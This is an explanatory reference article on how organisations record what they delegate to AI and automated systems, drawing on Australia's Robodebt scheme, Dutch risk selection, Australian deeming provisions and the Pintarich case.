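# Records of what has been delegated to AI, and why

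## What a delegation record is

An organisation delegates to a machine when it lets a computer system make a decision or carry out a task that its staff would otherwise handle. A delegation record is any lasting record that shows what the organisation delegated, who delegated it, to what system, within what limits and why. It may be a signed legal document, a spreadsheet row, a public web page or a time-stamped log that the system writes as it runs. A large organisation can hold all of these in different departments that never compare them.

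Delegation records exist to show which decisions machines make in an organization, since when, and who decided that they should. An auditor needs this information at the start of a review, a court needs it when someone contests a decision, and a new manager needs it when taking over a process that seems to run by itself. The manager's need has become more pressing with AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over several steps, with little or no human input between them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that an agent can keep following its instructions long after the person who set it up has left the job.

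Outsiders often cannot get a clear answer about what has been delegated. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information in Australia, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies whose statutes allow them to automate decisions. Four agencies disclosed that they did so, but none of them made clear how. Nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them at all. These figures, from the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, show what a member of the public can find with simple searches. The reviewers did not question the agencies, and an agency permitted to automate may never have done so, so a website that doesn't mention automation does not prove that the agency lacks internal records. Published statements can also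 mislead. One regulator had stated that it used no AI in decision-making without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still have been accurate, because a fee calculator need not use AI. The OAIC has since updated its publication guidelines to implement the review's recommendations, according to its *ICON alert edition 30*.

It can be as hard to establish when the terms of a delegation took effect as what they are. In early 2023 lawyers challenged the UK Home Office over a tool that flags marriages for possible investigation. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, the replies showed that a person had been required to review every flagged case since "at least the end of 2021". A couple flagged before then cannot tell from this whether anyone had to look at their case. The tool had also gone from eight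 criteria to six, and it remained unclear whether the criteria the lawyers already knew of were still in use.

### Delegation and its three degrees

Delegation here means handing a decision or task to an automated system while someone else stays answerable for it. Recent writing on AI agents often covers only the handover. For example, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind distinguish delegation from splitting a job into pieces, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who accounts for the outcome.

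They also exclude tasks simple enough for an ordinary software subroutine. That limit makes sense for designing agents but would be a mistake for record-keeping, because simple arithmetic can do great harm at scale. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, relied on averaging people's income. The OAIC accordingly wants agencies to disclose everything from simple calculators to machine learning.

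The definition also needs to include the ability to take the task back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which analyses account holders' right to let software act for them online, makes revocability part of that right, arguing that delegation without it begins to resemble a transfer of the account. Similarly, a housing department that can no longer run its repairs desk without the software has in practice given the task away, though it is still responsible for the result.

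Some delegations produce no record of their own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a delegation implicit when a system infers its authority from an instruction or the context of a session, and explicit when the act of delegating produces something concrete, such as a digital token or a recorded policy decision. An employee who types "sort out the backlog" into an agent has delegated implicitly. The agent must work out what the backlog is and which actions it may take, because nobody has written either down.

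How much a system takes over comes in three degrees:

- It informs a person, by summarising a file, say, or matching data from two sources.
- It recommends a particular decision, which a person then accepts or rejects.
- It decides or acts itself.

Official usage comes close to this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a note for Australian officials who commission new legislation, counts all three as automated decision making, but calls for express authority in legislation only where the system makes the decision. Australian privacy law groups them differently. From 10 December 2026, a start date confirmed in the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), organisations covered by a new transparency duty must list in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make alone. They must also list the kinds for which a program does something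 "substantially and directly related" to the decision, as the law firm Hamilton Locke explains in its guide *Transparency in automated decision-making*. A firm recommendation would seem to fall into the second group. A summary might too, depending on how much the official relies on it.

Other schemes use finer steps. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work alongside AI, has four tiers. In the lowest, the AI supports a person who does the work. In the next, a person reviews everything the AI produces before it goes out. In the upper two, the AI's output goes out without individual review. In one of these, people check it by sampling; in the other, they watch for exceptions and audit from time to time. These two tiers differ in supervision but not in who takes the decision, so three degrees are enough here.

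The distinction between recommending and deciding is the one most likely to break down in practice. A clerk who accepts every recommendation has stopped deciding, even if the paperwork says the system only recommends. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, says the software should tell officials expressly that the final decision is a matter for their own judgement. Such a reminder is easy to add but probably also easy to ignore. Better evidence that staff are still deciding would be a count of how often they depart from the system's recommendations, whether at a repairs desk or in a benefits office. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI laboratories, holding that the most telling number about control is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The public seldom learns even whether a system is meant to recommend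 or decide. In New South Wales, the NSW Ombudsman found that people have limited visibility of when and how such systems support or replace the work of public servants.

### Seven questions for a full record

The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to design their systems so that an outsider can see who made a decision, under what authority, and how. That works for a single decision. The closest thing to a model for recording the standing arrangement behind thousands of decisions is Bara's "delegation registry", a document in which a team keeps a current record of what it has delegated, at which tier, why, and with what results so far. Bara also requires a human owner for every output and a way to return the work to humans. He has not tested the scheme in the field, and he deliberately leaves out agents that delegate to other agents.

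The list below builds on both. It is this reference's own set of criteria for judging each kind of record and does not come from any law or standard.

1. What did the organisation hand over, and to which of the three degrees?
2. Who handed it over, and on what authority?
3. To which system, and which version of it?
4. Within what scope, meaning which actions, on which resources, up to what amount, and until when?
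5. For what reason?
6. What has the system done under the delegation?
7. How can the organisation take the delegation back?

Every answer in a delegation record needs a date because it can change. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) discusses a German proposal for a national register that would time-stamp and version all its data. With a history like that, the Home Office could have said when manual review began and which criteria applied at the time.

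Sources disagree about how to identify who is responsible. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel wants the law to nominate a responsible person by position or title. Rosenbacke and colleagues reject titles and want a person who can explain afterwards why they took the decision. A record can include both a title and a name. The title is still useful if the official who approved the system leaves while it is in use, and the name helps an investigator find someone who remembers the reasons.

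The version matters because old decisions sometimes have to be revisited. Agencies sometimes have to decide a case under an earlier year's rules, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises them to build systems that can keep and run earlier versions of their rules. An auditor who knows only that "the eligibility tool" refused an application in March cannot check the refusal by running the tool in November, because the tool may have changed.

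Scope becomes harder to record when an agent passes work on. The hand-overs from a person to an agent, and from that agent to others, form a delegation chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models these hand-overs on the delegation of duties in contract law, and lets an agent pass on portions of its authority with a narrower scope. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents the chain as a graph whose points are people, agents and tools. Each line between two points is one act of delegation, which carries goals, context, authority and accountability, and no party may receive more authority than the one before it held. The record therefore needs to answer the seven questions for every hand-over in the chain, because answers for the first hand-over alone do not show what the last agent could do.

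Revocation, the withdrawal of delegated authority, stops future actions but does not undo past ones. Tomašev and colleagues count reversibility among the basic properties of a task. An agent's draft of an email is easy to discard, but sending an email, completing a trade or deleting a database is hard to reverse. Where the effect cannot simply be erased, the organisation needs a compensating action, a later step that offsets it, such as a refund.

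### The kinds of record

No common type of record covers all seven questions. The main ones are these:

- An instrument of delegation is the signed legal document by which an office-holder lets someone else exercise a power. It bears on who delegated and within what scope.
- An inventory is an organisation's own list of the AI or automated systems it uses, and it can be badly wrong: California's government found six high-risk systems in use a year after reporting none, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).
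- An algorithm register is a published list of such systems, with a description of each.
- An impact assessment is a structured questionnaire about a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, which staff complete before or during use. Reasons belong here if they belong anywhere.
- An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did. Where one agent calls another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wants it to hold the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome.
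- Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of software or data: who or what made it, from what, and by which steps. It helps to settle which version was running.
- A credential is a digital proof that an agent presents to a service. It can carry explicit limits on the agent's authority, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes, and in the design of South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a cryptographic link to the person who granted it.

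Few of these records are compulsory everywhere, and some duties to keep them have yet to start. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act's record-keeping article applies only from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

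### An example: the housing office

An invented case shows what full answers look like. A city housing office delegates sorting tenants' repair requests to an AI agent. The agent may approve jobs up to 500 euros, and it delegates ordering contractors to a second agent.

| Question | The housing office's answer | Where a reader would look |
|---|---|---|
| What | Sorting repair requests by urgency and approving small jobs. Up to 500 euros the agent decides; above that it recommends and a clerk decides. | Inventory, algorithm register |
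| Who | The head of housing, by name and title, under the city's rules on spending powers, on 2 March 2026 | Instrument of delegation |
| Which system | Sorting agent, version 2.1; ordering agent, version 1.4 | Provenance |
| Scope | City-owned flats, 500 euros a job, until 28 February 2027. The ordering agent may order only what the sorting agent or a clerk has approved, from the city's list of contractors. | Instrument, credentials |
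| Reason | Tenants waited eleven days on average for a first reply. | Impact assessment |
| What it has done | Each request, approval, amount and order, with the time and the agent responsible | Event logs of both agents |
| Way back | The head of housing withdraws the authority, technicians disable both agents' credentials, and two clerks take over the sorting. Staff cancel or pay for orders already with contractors. | Partly the instrument; the rest needs a written plan |

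Even this small system has two degrees of delegation, one below a set sum of money and another above it. An inventory with a single box for "type of automation" would describe it incorrectly, whichever option the office ticked.

The limit of 500 euros also allows more spending than it seems to, because it applies to each job. A thousand approvals at 450 euros would all be in scope and would commit the city to 450,000 euros. A repair costing 1,400 euros could go through as three smaller jobs without a clerk seeing it. Unless the record contains a limit on the total and a rule about splitting jobs, a reader cannot tell whether the head of housing meant to allow either of these.

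If the head of housing approved the ordering agent along with the sorting agent, the table is complete. If the sorting agent acquired the ordering agent later, through a software update or a setting that a technician changed, then "who" has a different answer for the second hand-over, and quite possibly nobody wrote it down. With an event log that lists only the sorting agent as the caller, an auditor could trace the second hand-over to that agent but not to any person at the city.

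## How organisations lose track of what they have automated

The housing office may never have written down who authorised its second agent. More often, somebody in an organisation once knew what a system was for and who had agreed to it, but that knowledge was gradually lost while the system kept running. A tool meant to advise starts making decisions without anyone approving the change. Software designers take over rules that caseworkers used to apply. Products the organisation already owns gain AI functions, or staff use a tool without realising they should report it. The people who knew the reasons leave, and ministries merge or split.

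### Why the outcome outlives the reasons

James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's influential article *Organizational Memory* (1991) defines organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that can bear on present decisions. They locate it in five places: individuals, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the structure of roles, and the physical layout of the workplace. Outsiders such as former employees and regulators also hold information about the organisation's past.

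On this account, a past decision consists of the problem that prompted it and the response. Procedures and roles preserve the response well, because a clerk can follow a procedure for years without knowing what problem it was meant to solve. Preserving the reasons depends much more on what individuals remember and what somebody wrote down at the time.

Software makes the imbalance worse. A benefits system that applies a rule every night preserves the rule exactly, but nobody has to remember why the rule exists for the system to run. If the reason stops being true, the output looks the same. Walsh and Ungson warned that organisations can misuse memory by giving a routine response to a situation that needs a fresh one, and a program will do this until someone changes it.

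### How a data match became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case. For years before it began, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had compared the income recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Staff used mismatches to choose which files to review, about 20,000 a year, and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before raising a debt.

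From 2015 the data match largely replaced the official's decision it had previously informed. The department treated the tax figure as its main evidence of income. It could now raise a debt without the employer or the recipient confirming the figure, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

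The tax figure covered a long period, often a whole financial year, while the law set benefits by what a person earned in each fortnight. The system averaged the employer's total over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and assumed that the recipient had earned the same amount in each one.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, 13,000 dollars in all, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. If the employer reports the total as income for the whole year, the system averages it over 26 fortnights and gets 500 dollars a fortnight. The student then appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If that is more than a recipient may earn before the benefit is reduced, the system calculates an overpayment.

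DHS had evidence early on that the method was unreliable. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. In pilots the following year, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department. This mattered because the system averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the pilots for the head of the department, but an internal email of November 2015 recorded that it was "not progressing". The Commission could not establish whether she was told the results orally or not at all.

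### How the legal advice dropped out of the papers

A second department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for the legislation. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014, without an agenda or minutes. DSS then asked its lawyers, who wrote that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS's policy staff raised the same objection. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the legal advice to DHS at the time. DSS did, however, put its concerns to DHS in writing in January 2015.

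Over the next two months the objection disappeared from the papers.

| Date | Document | Averaging | Need for new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Legal and policy advice inside DSS | Identified as the method | Doubts about whether existing law allows averaging |
| 23 January 2015 | DHS redraft of a minute to the minister | All references removed | Reference removed |
| 20 February 2015 | The minute as the minister signed it | Intended, but hard for a reader to spot | Stated, with no clear link to averaging |
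| 3 March 2015 | Draft budget proposal | Absent | "Not required", in effect |
| 25 March 2015 | Proposal before Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee | Absent, with an assurance that the assessment of income would not change | No warning |

Cabinet members who had not followed the proposal could not tell from its last version that it would change how the department proved a debt. When they approved the scheme, they formally approved the move from informing decisions to making them, but they did not know they were doing so.

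Some of this was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but lacked the admissible evidence to refer either to prosecutors. It concluded that the other four people referred by the Royal Commission had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

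The Ombudsman had opened an investigation in early 2017, after widespread complaints about wrong debts. DSS officials met his staff in January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained, from someone who had worked on it, a new opinion that averaging was permissible as a last resort. The new opinion cited no statute or case, and it was the only one they sent him. But DHS had separately given him the February 2015 minute, which referred to new legislation, and his office asked DSS about it.

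DSS now produced the 2014 advice and claimed that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. That was untrue, because the plan had always let them do so. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately captured the law, and ministers and officials kept citing his report as proof that the scheme was legal. An old minute containing a trace of the original objection had come close to exposing the problem. If the minute had left out the objection, as the proposal to Cabinet did, the Ombudsman's staff would have had much less to ask about.

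### Staff who leave and departments that change

By 2018 some of the people in charge of Robodebt did not know how weak its legal basis was. DHS told its new minister that the basis was "sound". The department's new head asked her chief counsel more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and received an assurance that, in the Royal Commission's judgement, had no reasonable basis. Neither the minister nor the department head had helped design the scheme, and the system gave them no reason to doubt it because it ran as it always had.

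In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS in a draft that the law did not permit it to determine a person's entitlement by averaging tax data. According to the Attorney-General's Department, DSS paid the invoice but never had the draft finalised. The official who had ordered the advice handed over her acting role a few weeks later, and the Commission accepted that her successor never heard about it. A colleague compiled a chronology of the legal advice on the scheme, with copies, and gave the folder to the official who had ordered the draft, who later left the department. The scheme continued for more than a year.

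That folder would have answered most questions about the reasons for Robodebt and the objections to it. It failed because only one manager received it and nobody had to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record why not. Under that rule, a successor would find at least a date and a reason.

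Tribunal rulings had just as little effect. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. DHS corrected individual debts when the tribunal told it to, but kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so lawyers for other recipients could not easily find them.

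Reorganisation can cause the same loss across a whole ministry. The new body inherits systems that have to keep running, but the files that explain them may stay in an archive or go to a third department, and an instrument of delegation may name an office that no longer exists. DHS became Services Australia in 2019 and, soon afterwards, an agency within the social services portfolio, but the Commission's overview does not trace any loss of knowledge to these changes. The long-standing division between DHS and DSS did more visible damage. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. Services Australia received the opinion on 24 September. Its minister learned of it on 29 October, and DSS, which was responsible for the legislation, on 7 November.

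On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, it later repaid 746 million Australian dollars to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling 1.751 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save 1.7 billion over five years. The overview gives no total for the number of debts, but it records that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. The Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government to reconstruct how this had happened.

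### Rules that move from caseworkers to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes a slower kind of loss, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and use their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer program structures what they can do. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles the case from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly manage the system, improve it or answer questions about it.

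When casework is automated, discretion passes to system designers, legal staff and IT specialists, who have to turn a statute into exact instructions and settle whatever it leaves open, such as whether income is "earned" on the day of the work or on payday. A caseworker who answers that question leaves a note in one file, and the applicant can contest the answer. A designer answers it once for everybody, perhaps in a specification that no lawyer reads again, and possibly without anyone, including the designer, thinking of it as a decision.

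Officials can also stay in their roles after losing their discretion. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Australian aged-care assessors spent most of a year unable to override an automated tool that made the final decision on older people's support packages. By then, the government had still not adopted the legal framework for automated decisions that the Royal Commission had recommended.

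The law can change while the code that applies it stays the same. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Decision-makers once had to cut or cancel payments after persistent failures, but a law passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the computer systems kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that 964 people were affected.

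The government then asked the consultancy Deloitte to review the system, which it did from December 2024 to June 2025, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* explains that one question was whether the rules in the code could be traced clearly to the law and policies behind them. Brookes reported in *‘Failure on top of failure’* that Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's automated decisions were valid. An agency in this position can see what its system does but cannot show on whose authority it acts.

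### Tools that nobody reports

An organisation can also acquire automation without deciding to. Suppose the housing office bought software for its repair desk in 2021, and in a 2025 update the supplier added a function that predicts which requests are urgent and moves them up the queue. The city's purchasing file still describes a ticketing system. No official signed anything in 2025, and the supplier's release notes may be the only document that mentions the new function. An auditor who checks all the city's approvals will miss it, because the city required approval to buy the software but had no procedure for approving later changes.

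Staff can also knowingly use a tool for years without recognising it as the kind they have to report. A Dutch study found signs of this in public bodies that use automated risk selection, in which software picks out applications or files for an official to examine more closely. Two consultancies, Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners, carried out the study in 2025 for a network of public service agencies. The interior ministry helped fund it and was closely involved. The government responded in June 2026 with a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026).

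The researchers noted that agencies may not recognise all their risk-selection tools as such, because it remains unclear what counts. The ministry had the same impression from its conversations with agencies. One difficulty is telling plain selection from risk selection, which involves profiling people. A program that pulls every fiftieth application for a check does not profile anyone, while a score built from age, household type and neighbourhood clearly does. It is harder to classify a rule, written by a team years ago, that flags applicants who have moved house twice in a year. The team may think of it as a spreadsheet filter, in which case it will not appear in the national algorithm register, where the government wants agencies to publish such tools.

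The study was meant to gather first impressions, and the ministry warns that the findings are incomplete, lack detail and do not generalise to all Dutch agencies. They also rest largely on the agencies' own accounts. People who overlook a tool will not mention it in an interview, so the researchers could not say how many tools go unrecognised.

Even where staff recognise a tool, little evidence of its use remains. The interviewees said that they neither keep nor share the selections, and that their decision letters do not mention that risk selection played a part, though some agencies were working on adding this. They also said that an official always examines a selected file before taking any decision with legal effect.

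The government counts deleting selections as a protection. The Dutch data protection authority had advised in 2024 that agencies may use risk selection without a specific law if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that the selection has no other significant effect on the person. If an agency discards the selection after use, a suspicion from one year cannot prejudice the official who opens the same person's file the next year or spread to other agencies. This is a real benefit to people whom the software flagged wrongly.

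It also removes the evidence of what the tool did. A woman whose benefit stops after a check cannot find out from the letter that software chose her file, and the agency may be unable to tell her if she asks later. The agency also cannot easily show that its officials make their own judgements. It would have to compare how often they decide against people in files the software selected and in similar files that reached them in other ways, which requires knowing which files the software selected. The authority's other conditions include testing periodically for discrimination and telling people about the selection when a decision follows. An agency could run some tests by applying the tool again to old data, if it had kept the old version, but this would show what the tool would select and not what officials did with the result.

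The ministry does not discuss this drawback in its letter. Agencies could avoid much of it by storing selections separately from the case files, giving access to auditors but not caseworkers, and deleting the selections after a fixed period. A wrong flag would still exist until then, and the protection would depend on the agency keeping caseworkers from seeing it.

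## Legal authority for decisions made by machines

Long before they used computers, government agencies had to record which official could make which decision. An Act of Parliament usually gives a power to one senior person, such as a minister or the secretary who runs a department. That person cannot decide a hundred thousand applications, so public law has ways to pass the work down, all of which rely on a human receiving it. An agency that wants software to decide needs a separate legal basis, which Australia has been building gradually since 2001.

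### How officials delegate to one another

A secretary can delegate a statutory power to another official only if the Act that gives the power allows it, and Acts usually allow this for only some powers. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) on delegations warns officials who commission federal legislation that Senate committees look for limits on which powers can be delegated or to whom. A provision that let a secretary delegate to every employee of the department would need special justification.

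The secretary then signs an instrument of delegation, which lists the powers, names the offices whose holders may use them and sets any conditions, such as a maximum sum. Because the instrument can name an office rather than a person, it stays in force when someone new takes the job. The secretary can usually give delegates general directions, but telling a delegate to refuse a particular application would probably be unlawful. Delegates cannot pass the powers on unless the Act allows it, whatever the terms of the instrument. The secretary can still use the powers, and if someone challenges a delegate's decision, the law generally treats that decision as the secretary's own.

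Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, a power to make an instrument normally includes the power to revoke or vary it, so an official who can sign a delegation can normally revoke it by signing another document. Decisions that delegates have already made still stand.

Finding the right instrument can be harder. Federal delegations take effect without an entry on the public register of legislation, and they do not lapse after a set period as many regulations do. Someone who finds an old one must also check the current Act, because Parliament's changes to a delegated power generally apply to the delegation without a new signature. Agencies therefore keep registers of the delegation instruments in force, listing the power, office, conditions and date for each. Western Australia's Local Government Act 1995 requires councils to have such a register, and requires delegations under the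 Act to be reviewed at least once every financial year. A good register shows who may decide and within what scope, but not why the secretary delegated the power or how the delegates have used it.

### Officials who act in a minister's name

Many official decisions need no instrument of delegation. In the English case *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a factory challenged a wartime requisition because an official had handled the matter without the minister considering it. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. Australian courts also accept the principle, although a particular Act may require the minister to decide personally.

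The rule is practical, but it leaves few records. An auditor who finds nothing in the register of delegations cannot conclude that the official lacked authority, because the evidence may be a job description, an internal manual or the department's long-standing practice.

Lord Greene also expected ministers to answer for their choice of official, including choosing someone too junior for the work. This assumes a person whose competence the minister can judge and whom others can question later, which weakens the argument that a program acts for the minister much as a clerk does. Australian agencies cannot rely on that argument in any case, because federal drafting guidance requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes decisions under an Act.

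### Software and the deeming provision

Software also does not fit the ordinary instrument of delegation, because it holds no office for the instrument to name. When delegates are fairly junior, an Act may require the secretary to be satisfied that they have suitable training or experience, which makes little sense for a program. The company that supplies the program usually holds no public office either. *Automated Decision-Making and Delegation* (Hofmann, 2022) uses the law of delegation to examine accountability for automated decisions in the European Union, and treats the role of private companies as a separate question.

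The Office of Parliamentary Counsel states the Australian position: "Any delegation must be to a human decision-maker." If the invented housing office worked under this rule and approving repairs were a statutory power, the head of housing could hold the power but could not name the sorting agent as a delegate in the instrument.

Australian statutes get around this with a deeming provision, a clause under which the law treats one thing as if it were another. It typically works like this:

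1. The Act lets a senior person, say the secretary, arrange for a computer program to make decisions under listed sections.
2. The secretary makes the arrangement, usually in writing or by a legislative instrument.
3. The program decides a case.
4. The law treats the result as the secretary's decision, so the secretary has to defend it.
5. If satisfied that the result is not "the correct or preferable one", the secretary may substitute another decision.

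The fourth step resembles ordinary delegation, with a large difference in how decisions are explained. A human delegate has considered the case, so a tribunal can ask why they decided it as they did. A person might not consider an automated decision until someone complains, so the explanation has to come from the system's records and from the arrangement, which takes the place of the instrument of delegation.

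The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* on automated decisions (November 2025 version) recommends that an agency publish the fact that it has such an arrangement and which decisions the arrangement covers. The agency should also publish what it has done to ensure that the system makes only decisions a person could validly make, and how it checks quality. Whoever controls the system should tell each affected person that a system made the decision. The note describes these steps as good practice, so they bind an agency only if Parliament writes them into the Act.

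The fifth step was an expected safeguard, but the note left important choices to the drafters, including whether the secretary must consider substituting a decision when an applicant asks. Without that duty, the power to correct a mistake could go unused.

Four months later, most of this detail was gone. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), dated 5 March, still requires a nominated human decision-maker and calls for transparency requirements and safeguards. It refers officials to the Attorney-General's Department for the content of those requirements and safeguards, and they must consult the department before asking for such a provision. That may produce more consistent laws, but the public can no longer learn from the note what a new provision should contain.

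### Pintarich and the computer-generated letter

Deeming matters because without it a court may find that nobody made a decision. The outcome of the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) depended on a letter of this kind. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1,157,000 Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to use the Deputy Commissioner's powers in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

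Celantano spoke to Pintarich and agreed that he could pay a lump sum by the end of January. Celantano then keyed some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it from another place. Celantano did not read it. The letter, in the Deputy Commissioner's name, accepted $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest, about $318,000 less than the November statement. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

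In May 2016 the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the December letter had already settled the matter and that the office could not decide it again. The Deputy Commissioner replied that there had been no decision in December. He did not make the narrower argument that there had been a decision but a legal error made it invalid.

All three judges read the letter as Pintarich did, but the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, found against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, and thought that such cases were unlikely to arise often.

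Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was before him, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr thought that nobody could safely rely on an agency's letter if the agency could disown it by pointing to what an officer had been thinking. He also thought that the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since computers already made many government decisions. He doubted that the problem would stay rare, and he was probably right, because any agency that sends letters from templates, or from text drafted by an AI system, can send one that differs from what its officer concluded.

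The two approaches require different records. On the majority's approach, an agency needs evidence of what an official concluded, on which question and when. Celantano's note of the telephone call recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of interest, which helped the tax office show that it had not yet decided whether to remit the interest. A person in Pintarich's position has the letter but not the file, so they cannot tell whether the letter reflects a conclusion that an official reached.

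Under Kerr's approach, the letter itself matters most. The agency would need an exact copy of what it sent, the version of the template, and proof that the sender had authority. It would also have a strong reason to make someone read each letter before sending it. The tax office had weak evidence of how its letter was produced. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter, and nothing before the court showed which of the "hundreds of template letters" he had used.

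Celantano had the legal power to cancel the full amount, but he believed he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than 75,000 dollars. The trial judge treated this mistaken belief as one reason to find that he had not made a decision.

*Pintarich* did not settle whether a fully automated decision is valid, and the majority accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every issue. The missing mental process should matter much less where a deeming provision applies. Such a provision might not have helped Pintarich, because a person was supposed to decide about the interest and the computer only produced the letter.

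### Forty-six Acts and a promised framework

Parliament has authorised automated decision-making one Act at a time. A desk review in the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) identified 46 Acts with provisions that allow it, in areas such as migration, aged care and veterans' benefits. An early provision, added to social security law in 2001, allows the secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The provisions differ in whether they include safeguards and whether they cover only specific decisions or also other official actions, such as conducting a hearing. As an example of a fuller model, the department gives a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders, which requires the chair of the communications regulator to publish the existence of any arrangement for automated decisions and the provisions it covers.

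The Royal Commission into Robodebt criticised this piecemeal approach in 2023. In Recommendation 17.1, it said the government should consider one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under that framework, agencies would explain their use of automation in plain language on their websites, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it said the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Because both recommendations are worded only as "should consider", a government can accept them without promising a law.

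A public consultation ended in January 2025. On 20 July 2026, ministers promised to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (date from MLex, *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities*, 2026). *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the statement by Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, puts the Attorney-General in charge but sets no deadline. The legal scholar Henry Fraser describes it as a renewed commitment to a recommendation the Royal Commission made three years earlier.

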